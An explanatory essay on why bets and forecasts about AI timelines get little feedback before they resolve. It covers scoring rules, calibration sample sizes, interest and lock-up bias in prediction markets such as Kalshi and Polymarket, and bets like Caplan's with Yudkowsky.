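# Why bets on AI timelines give feedback only when they resolve, and what can be used before then

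## How a forecast gets feedback, and why AI timelines get so little

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or influence. Here, that level is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many forecasters instead use artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Estimates for these milestones range from next year to the second half of the century. A short-timeline claim assigns substantial probability to transformative AI arriving within a few years of the claim.

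People who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive sometimes bet on it, and many more enter probabilities on forecasting websites. Both practices come from areas such as sport, elections and the weather, where forecasters soon learn the answer and move on to another question. A forecaster of transformative AI may wait decades for a single answer.

### Bets, odds and arrival dates

Suppose Ana thinks transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving before 2030, and Ben thinks it has a 10% chance. They consider a bet in which Ben pays Ana $300 if it arrives before 2030 and Ana pays Ben $100 if it doesn't. If p is the probability of arrival, Ana's expected profit is 300p − 100(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 25%. Ben expects a profit when p is below 25%. Both therefore accept, and an onlooker learns only that Ana's probability is above 25% and Ben's is below it.

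A bet pays out at resolution, when a judge or platform officially declares the question true or false. That requires a criterion people can apply afterwards, and timeline claims often lack one. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether the prediction "AGI 2027" can be graded, discusses the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*. Benaich grades his own predictions every year, and of the previous ten he marked two right, five partly right and three wrong. But the last of his nine new predictions is just "AGI 2027", with no definition. Lee contrasts this with LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which defines AGI as a system that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. In June 2026, the panel's median date for AGI was 2050. The missing definition may explain some of the gap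 between 2027 and 2050, but nobody can say how much.

A single year is a poor summary of what most forecasters believe, because they spread their probability over many arrival dates and perhaps put some on never. About 1,900 people have answered the question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* on the forecasting platform Metaculus. One reading from 2026 gave a 25% chance by March 2028, 50% by 8 November 2030 (the median), and 75% by October 2036. Each of these is a yes-or-no forecast. In a later reading, from after 10 November 2026, the median had moved to 15 April 2030. Metaculus opened the question in August 2020, and the original listing gives 24 December 2199 as the scheduled resolution date.

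### From outcome to score

A forecaster gets feedback by stating a probability, waiting for the outcome, and scoring the forecast against it. The forecaster then uses a run of these scores to correct later forecasts. Two common scoring rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower Brier score is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other.

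Take a forecast of 80% that some AI system will pass a certain test by the end of the year.

| Outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| The system passes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | ln 0.8 = −0.22 |
| The system does not pass | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 | ln 0.2 = −1.61 |

Both are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Under the Brier score, someone who believes p and reports q expects a penalty of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.22 if they report 80%. Exaggerating adds only 0.01 on average, but the penalty for reporting 80% varies by 0.60 depending on the outcome, so a forecaster can learn little from a single score.

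The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules differ most near certainty. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives a Brier penalty of 1, the maximum, but a logarithmic score of minus infinity. The choice of rule can therefore determine who has the better record on rare and enormous events.

When a question stays open for a long time, scoring has to account for when each forecast was made. Forecasting tournaments, where participants may revise their answers until the question closes, usually average the Brier score over the days on which a person had a forecast standing. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that this favours people who wait, since the evidence usually improves with time. The paper proposes giving later errors more weight, because a forecaster who is right early and wrong late was probably lucky at the start. This is a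 sensible way to measure skill, but it is less useful to someone who had to act on the early forecast.

### Why calibration takes so many questions

Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely will happen. A single outcome can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If an event called 80% likely doesn't happen, the forecaster may have been overconfident, but even a well-calibrated forecaster would see this about one time in five.

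How many outcomes does it take? Imagine two forecasters who both say "80%" a great deal. For one of them those events happen 80% of the time, for the other 70%. An inspector wants a test that wrongly condemns the good forecaster no more than 5% of the time and catches the overconfident one 80% of the time. The same problem comes up in factories, where a manager has to decide whether the share of faulty products has drifted, and NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page from the American standards agency's engineering handbook, gives the formula. With 1.645 and 0.842 as the cut-offs on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%, the number of resolved questions is

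N ≥ [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]²

The terms in the numerator are 0.658 and 0.386. Their sum divided by 0.1 is 10.44, and the square of that is 109 after rounding up. NIST recommends a correction for treating whole numbers of hits as a smooth curve, and it adds 10. If the gap is half as large, so that the overconfident forecaster's events happen 75% of the time, the uncorrected figure rises to 419.

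All 109 have to be questions on which the forecaster said 80%. Someone who meets ten such questions a year needs eleven years. Schuler and colleagues analysed data on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament, and even there each person had an average of only about 43 scores across all levels of probability. Tournaments make up for some of this by comparing people on shared questions. The top 2% in that line of research, the superforecasters, beat the rest three years in a row. Most of their questions resolved within about a year.

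### One event, resolved once

The calculation assumes a fixed number of trials, the same probability in each, and independence between them. Stata's *power oneproportion*, the manual for that statistics program's version of the same test, lists these assumptions. Bets on transformative AI are far from independent. Suppose a forecaster makes 109 such bets, with different opponents, wordings and deadlines. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, nearly all of them will resolve the same way that year.

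If every pair of outcomes has correlation ρ, we can estimate a hit rate from n bets about as precisely as from n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. The 109 bets are therefore equivalent to about two independent bets at a correlation of 0.5, and to one at a correlation of 1.

A single outcome gives some information, measured by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the outcome is under one view than under another. If the event that our two forecasters called 80% likely happens, the ratio is 0.8 to 0.7, or 1.14, in favour of the calibrated one. An onlooker who began undecided between them would move from 50% to 53% confidence in that forecaster. Larger disagreements produce larger ratios. If one person said 90% and another said 5%, and the event happens, the ratio is 18 in favour of the first. A single resolution can therefore show who was closer on this question, but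 not whether their methods would work on another.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, treats this problem as central. AGI has not arrived, so nobody has a track record of forecasting it, and good calibration on precise, short-term questions may not carry over to vague, long-term ones. The review also finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the subject, relative to superforecasters, who know forecasting. It rates specific timeline predictions among the least robust signals available to a decision-maker, well below trends in computing power or investment. The review is not systematic, and language models drafted most of its text under human direction and checking, but its argument on this point depends on little beyond the fact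 that AGI has not arrived.

Forecasters have still revised their timelines. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and that the median in a large survey of AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. These revisions came from watching AI improve, not from resolved timeline questions. They may well be right, but when forecasters revise together, an outsider can't tell which of them had the best foresight. Forecasters do get feedback on nearer-term questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that, among the expert groups, superforecasters underestimated progress the most.

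### What people want feedback for

Feedback improves the forecaster, tells other people whom to trust, and rewards effort. A long delay does different damage in each case.

How much forecasters improve depends on how many times they make a forecast and see the result. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call rapid accuracy feedback a prerequisite for learning. An early list of the field's difficulties, Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), puts the lack of such feedback first. Sempere, a forecaster himself, also worried that forecasters learn habits from short-term questions that may mislead them on long-term ones. Assuming that "things change more slowly than you think" works well on questions that close within months, but it may work badly over decades, and forecasters may not know where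 they picked it up. Platforms also pay little, forecasting is mostly a hobby, and hobbyists leave as their careers advance, so many of those who answer a question about 2040 will have stopped forecasting by the time it resolves.

A person whose forecasts fared well has earned epistemic credit, meaning extra trust in what they say next, whether the forecasts took one year or thirty to resolve. But the audience wanted to know whom to trust earlier, and an unfinished record can be misleading. Sempere's example is a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who says 2% every year is exactly right, but receives a Brier penalty of 0.0004 for each year without a catastrophe, while a rival who says 0% receives none. The rival therefore leads until the catastrophe happens, which takes decades on average. If it happens in the fiftieth year, the accurate forecaster wins narrowly,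 with a total penalty of 0.98 against the rival's 1.00. If it happens after more than 99 quiet years, the rival stays ahead even then. The logarithmic score also puts the rival ahead until the catastrophe, but then gives them an infinite penalty.

Delay is a little less of a problem for rewards, since a sponsor can pay for careful work immediately. Karger and colleagues suggest giving titles and money to people who write good questions or persuasive explanations, as well as to those who forecast accurately. But a sponsor cannot pay for accuracy about a distant event until the question resolves. A bet does pay for that accuracy, but the stake stays locked up until resolution, which Sarma and colleagues count among the weaknesses of long-dated prediction markets. An early reward, such as an annual fee, keeps forecasters working without helping them learn how accurate they are.

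### The check and the decision

A claim about 2028 can be checked long before a claim about 2060. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) wrote that they all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive, probably in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have its automated researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. One of them had earlier put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. Readers can check the 2027 forecast at the start of 2028, but outsiders may not be able to see what a company would prefer, and the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Sempere had noticed the general problem with such assumptions, which is that a warning may prompt the measures that keep it from coming true, and a forecast conditional on no such measures then never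 resolves.

There is no such early test of the LEAP panel's forecast of 2050, which would still fit well if the predicted AI had not arrived by 2027, or even by 2035. Early arrival would count heavily against both the panel and anyone who said 2060. If the AI doesn't arrive, that soon becomes evidence only against people who named an early date, and how strongly it should count against them depends on how they spread their probability across the years.

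People who have to act on these claims must start before the claims resolve, because preparation takes time. Sarma and colleagues mention retraining programmes and stronger unemployment insurance, which need years of legislative and administrative work before they can help. If preparation takes three years, a government had to begin in 2025 to be ready for 2028, but can wait until 2057 to be ready for 2060. A government that does not know which date to believe also had to begin in 2025, three years before the first claim resolves. Sarma and colleagues conclude that on the shortest timelines the most consequential decisions may come before the evidence that would settle the dispute, and they advise preparing for several arrival dates at once.

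## What locked-up money does to long-dated bets

A prediction market is an exchange for small, standardised bets. Each contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people usually read a price of 30 cents as a probability of about 30%. This reading works well for an election next week but less well for a contract that settles in 2035, because the buyer pays today and could earn a return on that money elsewhere in the meantime. That forgone return, which economists call the opportunity cost, keeps some informed people out of long-dated markets and distorts the prices that the remaining traders set.

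### Why informed people stay out

Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, gives the example of a trader who finds a contract at 50 cents and believes the event has a 60% chance. She expects to get back 60 cents for every 50 she puts in, a gain of 20%. That is a superb return if the contract settles tomorrow, but over five years it comes to 3.7% a year, and a bond paying 4% earns more without the 40% risk of losing everything. The bond has the higher expected return if the contract takes more than ln 1.2 / ln 1.04 = 4.65 years to settle. If she would otherwise hold shares that return 10% a year, that threshold falls to less than two years.

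So even if she is right about the event, she has no reason to trade, and her knowledge never reaches the price. She would come in if the contract were cheap enough. The most she should pay is

price = probability × discount factor

where the discount factor is the value today of a dollar that arrives at settlement. At 4% a year it is 1/1.04ᵀ for a wait of T years, which gives 0.82 for five years and 0.68 for ten. She should pay at most 49 cents for the five-year contract and 41 cents for a ten-year one.

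This equation can't hold for both sides of a market at once. Exchanges also sell the opposite contract, "No", which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. A Yes and a No together always pay $1, and traders can create the pair for $1, so the two prices add up to about $1 however long the wait. If delay pushed the Yes price below the probability that the event happens, the No price would have to rise above the probability that it doesn't.

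Delay creates a range of probabilities around the market price at which a trader has no reason to bet. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derive the limits of this range. Suppose a trader wants b dollars at settlement for each dollar paid now. At 4% a year, b is 1.22 for a five-year wait and 1.48 for ten. Let p be the price of Yes and q the trader's own probability of Yes. A Yes contract costs p and pays q on average, so it is worth buying only if q > pb. A No contract costs 1 − p and pays 1 − q on average, so it is worth buying only if 1 − q > (1 − p)b, or q < 1 − (1 − p)b. A trader whose probability lies between these limits buys neither.

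| Price of Yes | Who stays out, five-year wait | Who stays out, ten-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 3% to 24% | everyone below 30% |
| 50 cents | 39% to 61% | 26% to 74% |
| 80 cents | 76% to 97% | everyone above 70% |

If a contract resolves in ten years and Yes trades at 20 cents, even someone certain that the event won't happen should not buy No, because the 80 cents it costs would grow to $1.18 in a bond and No pays only $1. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year contract should never trade below 32 cents or above 68, however unlikely or likely the event. Page and Clemen concede that their model fails here, because people on the exchange they studied did trade at extreme prices a year or more ahead. They suspect these traders were gamblers or people who wanted to move the price for an audience, and neither group has much reason to be accurate.

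### Why prices drift towards 50%

The limits are not equally far from the price. If Yes costs 80 cents and the wait is five years, a buyer must be at least 97% confident, which is 17 points above the price, while a seller's estimate needs to be only about 4 points below it. A longer wait drives away more buyers than sellers, so the price falls. When Yes costs 20 cents, more sellers leave and the price rises. Page and Clemen prove that a small increase in b has this effect whenever traders' beliefs cluster symmetrically around a single value, and under some looser conditions.

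Antweiler, in *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (2012), had already traced the bias to the two sides putting different amounts of money at risk. If a Yes contract costs 20 cents and is really worth 22, its buyer expects to make 10%. If it is really worth 18, the price is off by the same two cents, but the buyer of No pays 80 cents for something worth 82 and expects to make only 2.5%. Over a two-year wait, the 10% might beat a bank account and the 2.5% would not, so the price settles too high.

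A market on AI timelines would therefore overstate the chance that AGI arrives by dates most traders consider too early, and understate the chance that it arrives by dates they consider comfortably late. Short timelines would look more plausible than traders think they are.

Page and Clemen tested the theory on 512,612 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an early prediction market. The markets opened between 2002 and 2007, and nearly all lasted more than a month. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. For political events the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. Prices from more than 100 days before expiry were more biased than later ones.

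Waiting can't explain all of the bias in these data. Political markets ran only slightly longer than sports markets on average (257 days against 236), yet their bias was far larger. Page and Clemen can only suggest that more people may try to manipulate political prices. But delay helps explain why the bias survives. Page and Clemen tested a simple rule on the later half of the markets, buying anything above 50 cents and selling anything below. It returned 9.55% on average, but the profit disappears for a trader who discounts the future at 25% a year.

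### Measuring the discount

In 2025 the cryptocurrency-based exchange Polymarket had a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. For months, No traded at around 96 cents. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, interpret that price as a 4.2% return for tying up money for most of a year, rather than as a 4% chance of the Second Coming.

They looked for more contracts like this, where hardly anyone doubted the answer and any shortfall below $1 must come mostly from the delay. From 323,342 Polymarket markets, they kept those that stayed open for at least two weeks and had one side at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row, with no sharp reversal later. For each length of time to settlement, they took the highest prices, which should reflect the least doubt, and calculated the annual return a buyer would earn. This return, which they call the settlement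 wedge, averages 3.06% when they use the very highest prices, and 4.36% or 6.89% with slightly lower cut-offs.

The wedge is high in the last few days before a bet resolves, when a tenth of a cent amounts to a large annual rate. It falls as the time left increases, levels off at about 20 days, and rises again for longer waits, with a hump at around 230 to 260 days.

Gebele and Matthes then asked how much of the apparent error in distant prices this discount explains. Among contracts at 90 cents or more, the price fell short of the eventual outcome by an extra 1.7 cents for every additional 100 days of waiting. Dividing each price by its estimated discount factor removed 48%, 60% or 88% of that slope, depending on the cut-off. The reductions were just as large when they estimated the discount from one set of events and applied it to another. The lower end of the range is safer, because a lower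 cut-off includes contracts whose buyers had some real doubt, which Gebele and Matthes acknowledge inflates the estimated discount.

The correction barely improves overall accuracy, taking the Brier score from 0.1070 to 0.1063 for contracts more than 180 days from settlement, because most of the error came from not knowing what would happen. Only about 8% of the study's daily observations were that far from settlement, so it provides little evidence about waits of several years. If a wedge of 4.36% a year held for five years, a contract certain to pay $1 would trade at 81 cents, but that is a long extrapolation.

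Real markets are also limited as evidence because nobody knows the true probability of the events. Distant events are harder to predict, so the effect of waiting is hard to separate from the effect of ignorance. Maresca separated the two by simulating a market with ten traders, each played by the language model GPT-5.2. Every trader started with $10,000 and a private sample of 200 random draws from an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%. They traded for ten rounds and then invested their remaining cash. The event settled after either four days or two years. Over two years, a safe investment paid 8% and a risky one paid an expected 20%. In half of the sessions, the traders also earned the safe rate on their contracts. Maresca ran 100 sessions of each combination.

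| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in the market at the end | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Gap between best buying and selling prices | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

The long wait added 0.72 percentage points to the error, and interest removed about 83% of that. This result is fragile, because when Maresca measured the price as the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, instead of the last trade, the long wait added only 0.40 points, which was not statistically significant. The effect on participation is much clearer. Traders with a two-year wait kept most of their money out of the market unless they were paid interest.

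Maresca's figure of 0.72 points is much smaller than Page and Clemen's gaps of 4.7 and 7.4 points, partly because they measured different things. Page and Clemen's figures are the whole difference between price and frequency across all horizons, including any bias that a market settling next week would have. Maresca's figure is only what the extra waiting adds. The traders also differed in how they valued waiting. Page and Clemen think people on Intrade may have had high discount rates because they liked to bet often and a long contract stopped them, while the simulated traders only had to compare a contract with returns of 4% and 10% a year.

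Maresca's main explanation is that the simulated traders knew equally much about near and distant events, whereas much of the mispricing in older data may reflect real uncertainty about the future. This is only partly convincing, because uncertainty alone doesn't make events priced at 20% happen 15% of the time. It would have to lead to mistakes by traders, or to wide disagreement between traders with limited budgets, which can pull prices towards 50% even without a delay. The explanation also doesn't explain why a version of Antweiler's model, adapted to the simulation's conditions, implied a bias of 6 points. Under the long wait, the language models' trading volume was only 11% lower, which is more trading than the theory allows.

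Traders in AI timelines have far less information than 200 draws from the true probability would give them, and their estimates differ by decades. Their situation is more like Intrade's than the simulation's, so 0.72 points is probably too low an estimate for them.

### Interest on positions

Both of the largest prediction markets now pay people for holding some open positions. Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and on open positions in any of its prediction markets, to eligible users in the United States with an average monthly balance of at least $250. The rate was 4.05% when the payments began in October 2024. In March 2026, Polymarket was paying 4.00%, but only on 13 listed events. None of these concerned AI; they covered elections, national leaders losing office, and a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine. Polymarket funds the payments from its own treasury and can change the rate or cap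 the total.

Both platforms calculate interest on the current value of a position. A trader who buys at 50 cents earns half as much interest once the price falls to 25, even if she is as confident as ever.

Suppose the trader who believed 60% and paid 50 cents earned interest at Kalshi's rate. If the price stayed at 50 cents and she left the interest in her account, a 4% bond would take about 20 years to overtake the contract, compared with under five years without interest. But if her alternative is shares returning 10% a year, they would overtake it in 2.7 years, only slightly later than the 1.9 years without interest. People who expect AI to transform the economy soon may well expect even higher returns from shares.

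Paying interest on locked-up money may not remove the long-horizon bias. Intrade paid bank interest on balances above $20,000, and Page and Clemen still found the bias there. They suggest that skilled traders give up far more than bank interest when they wait, since someone who makes 2% per trade could earn over 10% from five quick trades with the same money.

Antweiler goes further and proposes that the exchange invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio suited to each trader's appetite for risk. Winners would collect the growth as well as the stake. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Mantic Monday* (2021), likes the idea but doubts that it could sustain a market for a century. At 5% a year, an index fund multiplies money 131 times in 100 years. Earning another 5% once, by correcting a mispricing, raises the multiple to 138. Finding shares that grow at 6% a year raises it to 339, so a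 clever investor would do that instead. The problem is milder over shorter periods, but an extra percentage point a year still overtakes a single 5% gain in a little over five years.

Polymarket also has a way to reduce the lock-up on questions with several mutually exclusive answers. Suppose a market divides the arrival of AGI into six date ranges, and a trader holds one No contract on each of five. At most one of those contracts can lose, so the trader is certain to receive at least $4. Polymarket lets the trader exchange the five contracts for $4 in cash and a Yes contract on the sixth range, so only the uncertain part stays locked up. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts in these markets trade closer to $1 than those in ordinary markets, especially when there are many possible answers. Timeline questions could use this design because they divide naturally into date ranges.

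### What AGI contracts trade at

Kalshi's AGI contract is a bet on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI. In April 2026, Solflare's listing *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* showed prices of 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

The last of these had about 3.7 years to run. Under Page and Clemen's formula, its price of 44 cents was compatible with any belief from 35% to 51% for traders who could earn 4% elsewhere and received no interest on the contract. Kalshi's interest removes most of that range for those who qualify. Even without interest, a firm sceptic who put the chance at 10% had good reason to trade, because buying No at 56 cents offered an expected return of nearly 14% a year. Lock-up can keep a price like this several points away from traders' beliefs, but it can't by itself explain why sceptics would leave it at 44 cents.

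Few people trade these contracts, at least on Polymarket. According to the market-data site Struct, by June 2026 504 traders had exchanged $78,000 on whether OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year. The previous year's version attracted 1,000 traders and $358,000, and its Yes contracts ended at a tenth of a cent. By comparison, Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in one week. Gouker (2026) puts total trading on Kalshi at about $142 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*.

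Traders evidently like betting on AI when the question settles soon. Something besides the wait also puts them off betting on AGI, because a contract that expires in December has only six months left by June. Perhaps most of them thought the answer was obvious, or did not want to bet on a company's choice of words.

### Selling before the answer is known

A private bet like Ana and Ben's pays only at resolution, unless both agree to end it sooner. But the owner of a contract on an exchange can sell it whenever someone wants to buy it. Suppose Ana buys a contract on AGI before 2035 for 20 cents in 2026 and sells it for 35 cents in 2028. She makes 75%, or 32% a year, and has locked up her money for two years instead of nearly nine. She can also spend the profit before AI arrives, which matters if she expects money to lose its value then.

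Alexander points out that this works only if information arrives before the contract resolves. His example is a contract on whether the world will warm by two degrees between 2021 and 2121. One trader's model predicts 0.05 degrees of warming a year and another's predicts 0.01. If ten years of measurements match the first model, the price of Yes might rise from 50 cents to 80, and a trader who holds Yes can sell 90 years early. A contract on which party will win the presidential election of 2100 is different. A little news may arrive over the decades as the population changes, but most of it will come in 2099, when voters know the candidates. Until then the price is unlikely to move much, and anyone with a good forecast must wait.

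People disagree about which of these examples AI resembles. Those who think ability grows steadily with computing power see relevant news every few months, while those who think AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet may consider the same news irrelevant and expect the decisive information to arrive late and all at once. Opinion can still shift a lot before a bet resolves. Anyone able to buy contracts on early AGI dates in 2020, before the Metaculus median moved earlier, could have sold them afterwards at a large profit.

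It is harder to tell whether such a profit rewards foresight about AI or about other traders. Ana made her 15 cents by selling to another trader after the market's estimate rose from 20% to 35%. She may have foreseen the progress that changed traders' minds. But suppose Carl made the same trades because he expected a famous researcher's bold prediction to excite the market. He would make 15 cents too. Both would keep their profits even if AGI had not arrived by 2035 and the contract became worthless to whoever held it then.

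One argument is that early profits still reveal foresight. In a well-functioning market, today's price equals the probability-weighted average of possible future prices, apart from interest. For example, a contract at 20 cents might have a 40% chance of going to 35 and a 60% chance of going to 10, which averages 20. Traders can therefore profit repeatedly only if they know something before others do, and if prices respond only to evidence about AI, what they know must be about AI.

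The weak point is the assumption about what moves prices. Prices track the event's probability only if some traders will buy underpriced contracts or sell overpriced ones, and hold them until they settle. A long wait drives those traders away. Without them, a price can follow fashion for years, and Carl's skill is as profitable as Ana's. Checking whether the price kept its gains as more evidence came in, or fell back within weeks, would help to distinguish Ana from Carl, but it would still measure them against other forecasters rather than the outcome.

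Some gains involve no foresight. Gebele and Matthes note that the price of a near-certain contract rises as settlement approaches, even if nobody changes their mind. At a discount rate of 4% a year, a contract certain to pay $1 rises from 82 cents with five years left to 96 cents with one year left, a gain almost as large as Ana's.

Selling also requires a buyer. Struct showed about $9,000 of liquidity, roughly the money available for trades, in the Polymarket contract on AGI in 2026. Anyone who tried to sell a stake of several thousand dollars would have pushed down their own sale price.

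### When the event, the ruling and the payout come apart

Even a trader who holds a bet to the end may have to wait for the payout after the event. On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome, and it becomes final if nobody objects within two hours. Disputes can go to a vote. Most markets settle on the day they were due to end, but Gebele and Matthes found people selling shares that were certain to win for about 99.9 cents to avoid waiting the last few hours. The wait can also be much longer. The day before the 2024 American election, *Polymarket users who bet on the presidential election might not see payouts* (Lake, 2024) reported that the exchange had warned winners they might have to wait until the inauguration, 11 weeks after the vote.

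With AI the lag could last years, because there may be no moment, like election night, when everyone learns the result. A system could meet a definition of AGI inside a company before outsiders have seen it, and they might then argue for a long time about whether it qualifies. Suppose two people bet on AGI by the end of 2028, a qualifying system exists in 2027, and general agreement comes only in 2030. If the rules require recognition by the deadline, the sceptic wins even though AGI arrived in time. Slow recognition can only turn a Yes into a No, so it hurts only the person betting on short timelines.

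A delay in recognizing AGI can lower a contract's price more than the discount for waiting does. For example, a trader might give AGI a 15% chance of arriving in each of 2027, 2028 and 2029, or 45% before 2030. If recognition takes a year, a contract that requires recognition before 2030 pays only if AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028. It is therefore worth 30 cents to this trader before any discount for waiting. Someone who read 30 cents as the chance of AGI before 2030 would be 15 points below the trader's estimate.

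The two sides could agree to let a judge decide in 2032 whether AGI had existed by the end of 2028. The delay allows time for a considered verdict, which protects the person who was right early, but three more years of lock-up at 4% a year reduce the value of that person's winning contract by 11%.

Kalshi and Polymarket avoid the problem by relying on an announcement from OpenAI, which anyone can check the same day. But OpenAI might build a system that most experts would call AGI and avoid the term, or use the term early to help sell the product. If another company built AGI first, the contracts would still resolve to No unless OpenAI made its own announcement in time. A 44% price for an announcement before 2030 therefore combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about what OpenAI will say, and readers can't separate the two from the price alone.

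When detailed criteria are written long in advance, traders can end up forecasting something other than the event the question is about. Alexander describes a question on the Foresight Exchange, a prediction market that opened in 1996, about whether the United States government would collapse by 2025. In 2021 it still stood at 20%, which seemed far too high. He thinks this was because the criteria counted a dollar so weak that gold cost $2,500 an ounce as a sign of collapse. If he is right, traders were forecasting the price of gold, which was then about $1,700 and could reasonably be given a 20% chance of reaching $2,500 in four years.

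## Why winning a bet on imminent AI may be worth little

Interest can compensate a trader for waiting, but not for being paid when money is no longer useful. Someone who bets that transformative AI will come soon gets paid only if it does, and by then they may be dead, too rich to care about the money, or unable to collect it.

In Ana and Ben's bet, Ana wins $300 if transformative AI arrives before 2030 and loses $100 if it doesn't. Let v be what a dollar is worth to her after arrival, compared with a dollar in a world where AI has not arrived. Her expected gain is

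300pv − 100(1 − p)

She puts p at 60%, so the bet is good for her only if v is above 0.22. If she expects a dollar to be worth a tenth as much after arrival, she should turn down a bet that looks generous on her stated beliefs. Ben could make the bet worth taking by offering more than $667. He could accept those terms if he agrees about v, because the dollars he would lose would be worth little to him too. As long as v is above zero, some odds will suit them both, but anyone who converts those odds directly into probabilities will get the wrong probabilities.

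Market prices have the same problem. Suppose every trader gives AGI a 50% chance by some date and puts v at a tenth. They will pay at most qv / (qv + 1 − q) for a Yes contract, where q is their probability, which comes to 9 cents. A low v therefore makes arrival look less likely than traders think it is. Lock-up makes very early arrival look more likely, and nobody can tell from the price alone which effect is larger.

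### Extinction, great wealth and disruption

If AI kills everyone, v is zero and no odds can make winning the bet worth anything. A sceptic who sells a contract on extinction never has to pay, so apart from the cost of waiting, sellers should accept any price above zero, whatever they believe. The price would therefore carry almost no information about the risk.

Even if AI made people very rich, v would usually stay above zero. Economists often assume that a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) defines transformative AI aligned with human values by growth in world output of more than 30% a year. If incomes grew 30% a year for ten years, the average person would be about 14 times richer and, on the economists' assumption, v would be about 0.07. It might not fall that far, because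 new products could give rich people more to spend money on. The paper cites a model in which new products keep extra money valuable however much people consume.

A bet that settles early in a boom avoids most of this loss. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes one made in August 2026. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American output per person grows by at least 15% in a single year, measured from its previous peak. At these odds, his side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%. To someone who has become 15% richer, a dollar is worth about what 87 cents was before, which raises the break-even probability only to 22%.

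Disruption short of collapse can push v above 1. If AI takes Ana's job and halves her income, a dollar is worth twice as much to her, so her bet with Ben becomes a kind of insurance, worth making at any probability above 14%. In Maresca's (2025) model, wealth also has strategic value once transformative AI exists, so households accept lower productive returns to accumulate it. But Ben may have lost his job too, and he might not pay. If Ana thinks there is only an even chance that he will, her break-even probability goes back up to 25%.

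Some bets cover several of these outcomes at once. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes one that runs to the end of 2044. Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for better or worse. He wins $5,000 if any of several extreme conditions holds in at least one year, such as world output of at least four times a baseline level. The money would matter little to him if the world had become far richer, but a good deal if it had become far poorer, so his acceptance is weak evidence of how likely he thinks either outcome is.

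### Paying the pessimist first

The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay at the start. In the version the economist Garett Jones described for Econlib (2012), someone who expects the world to end takes a dollar today and, if the world doesn't end, repays it with a normal return and a little extra. Jones called this "uninsurance", because the policy pays out only if things turn out fine. He suggested that repaying $2 after twelve years would be plenty with collateral, and perhaps $4 without it, since the hard part is convincing the sceptic that the borrower will repay.

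Bryan Caplan, also an economist, made a bet of this kind in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who fears AI will wipe out humanity. Under Caplan's published terms, he paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that nobody controls has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface then. Yudkowsky would therefore still have to pay if transformative AI arrived in 2028 and remade the economy without wiping out humanity.

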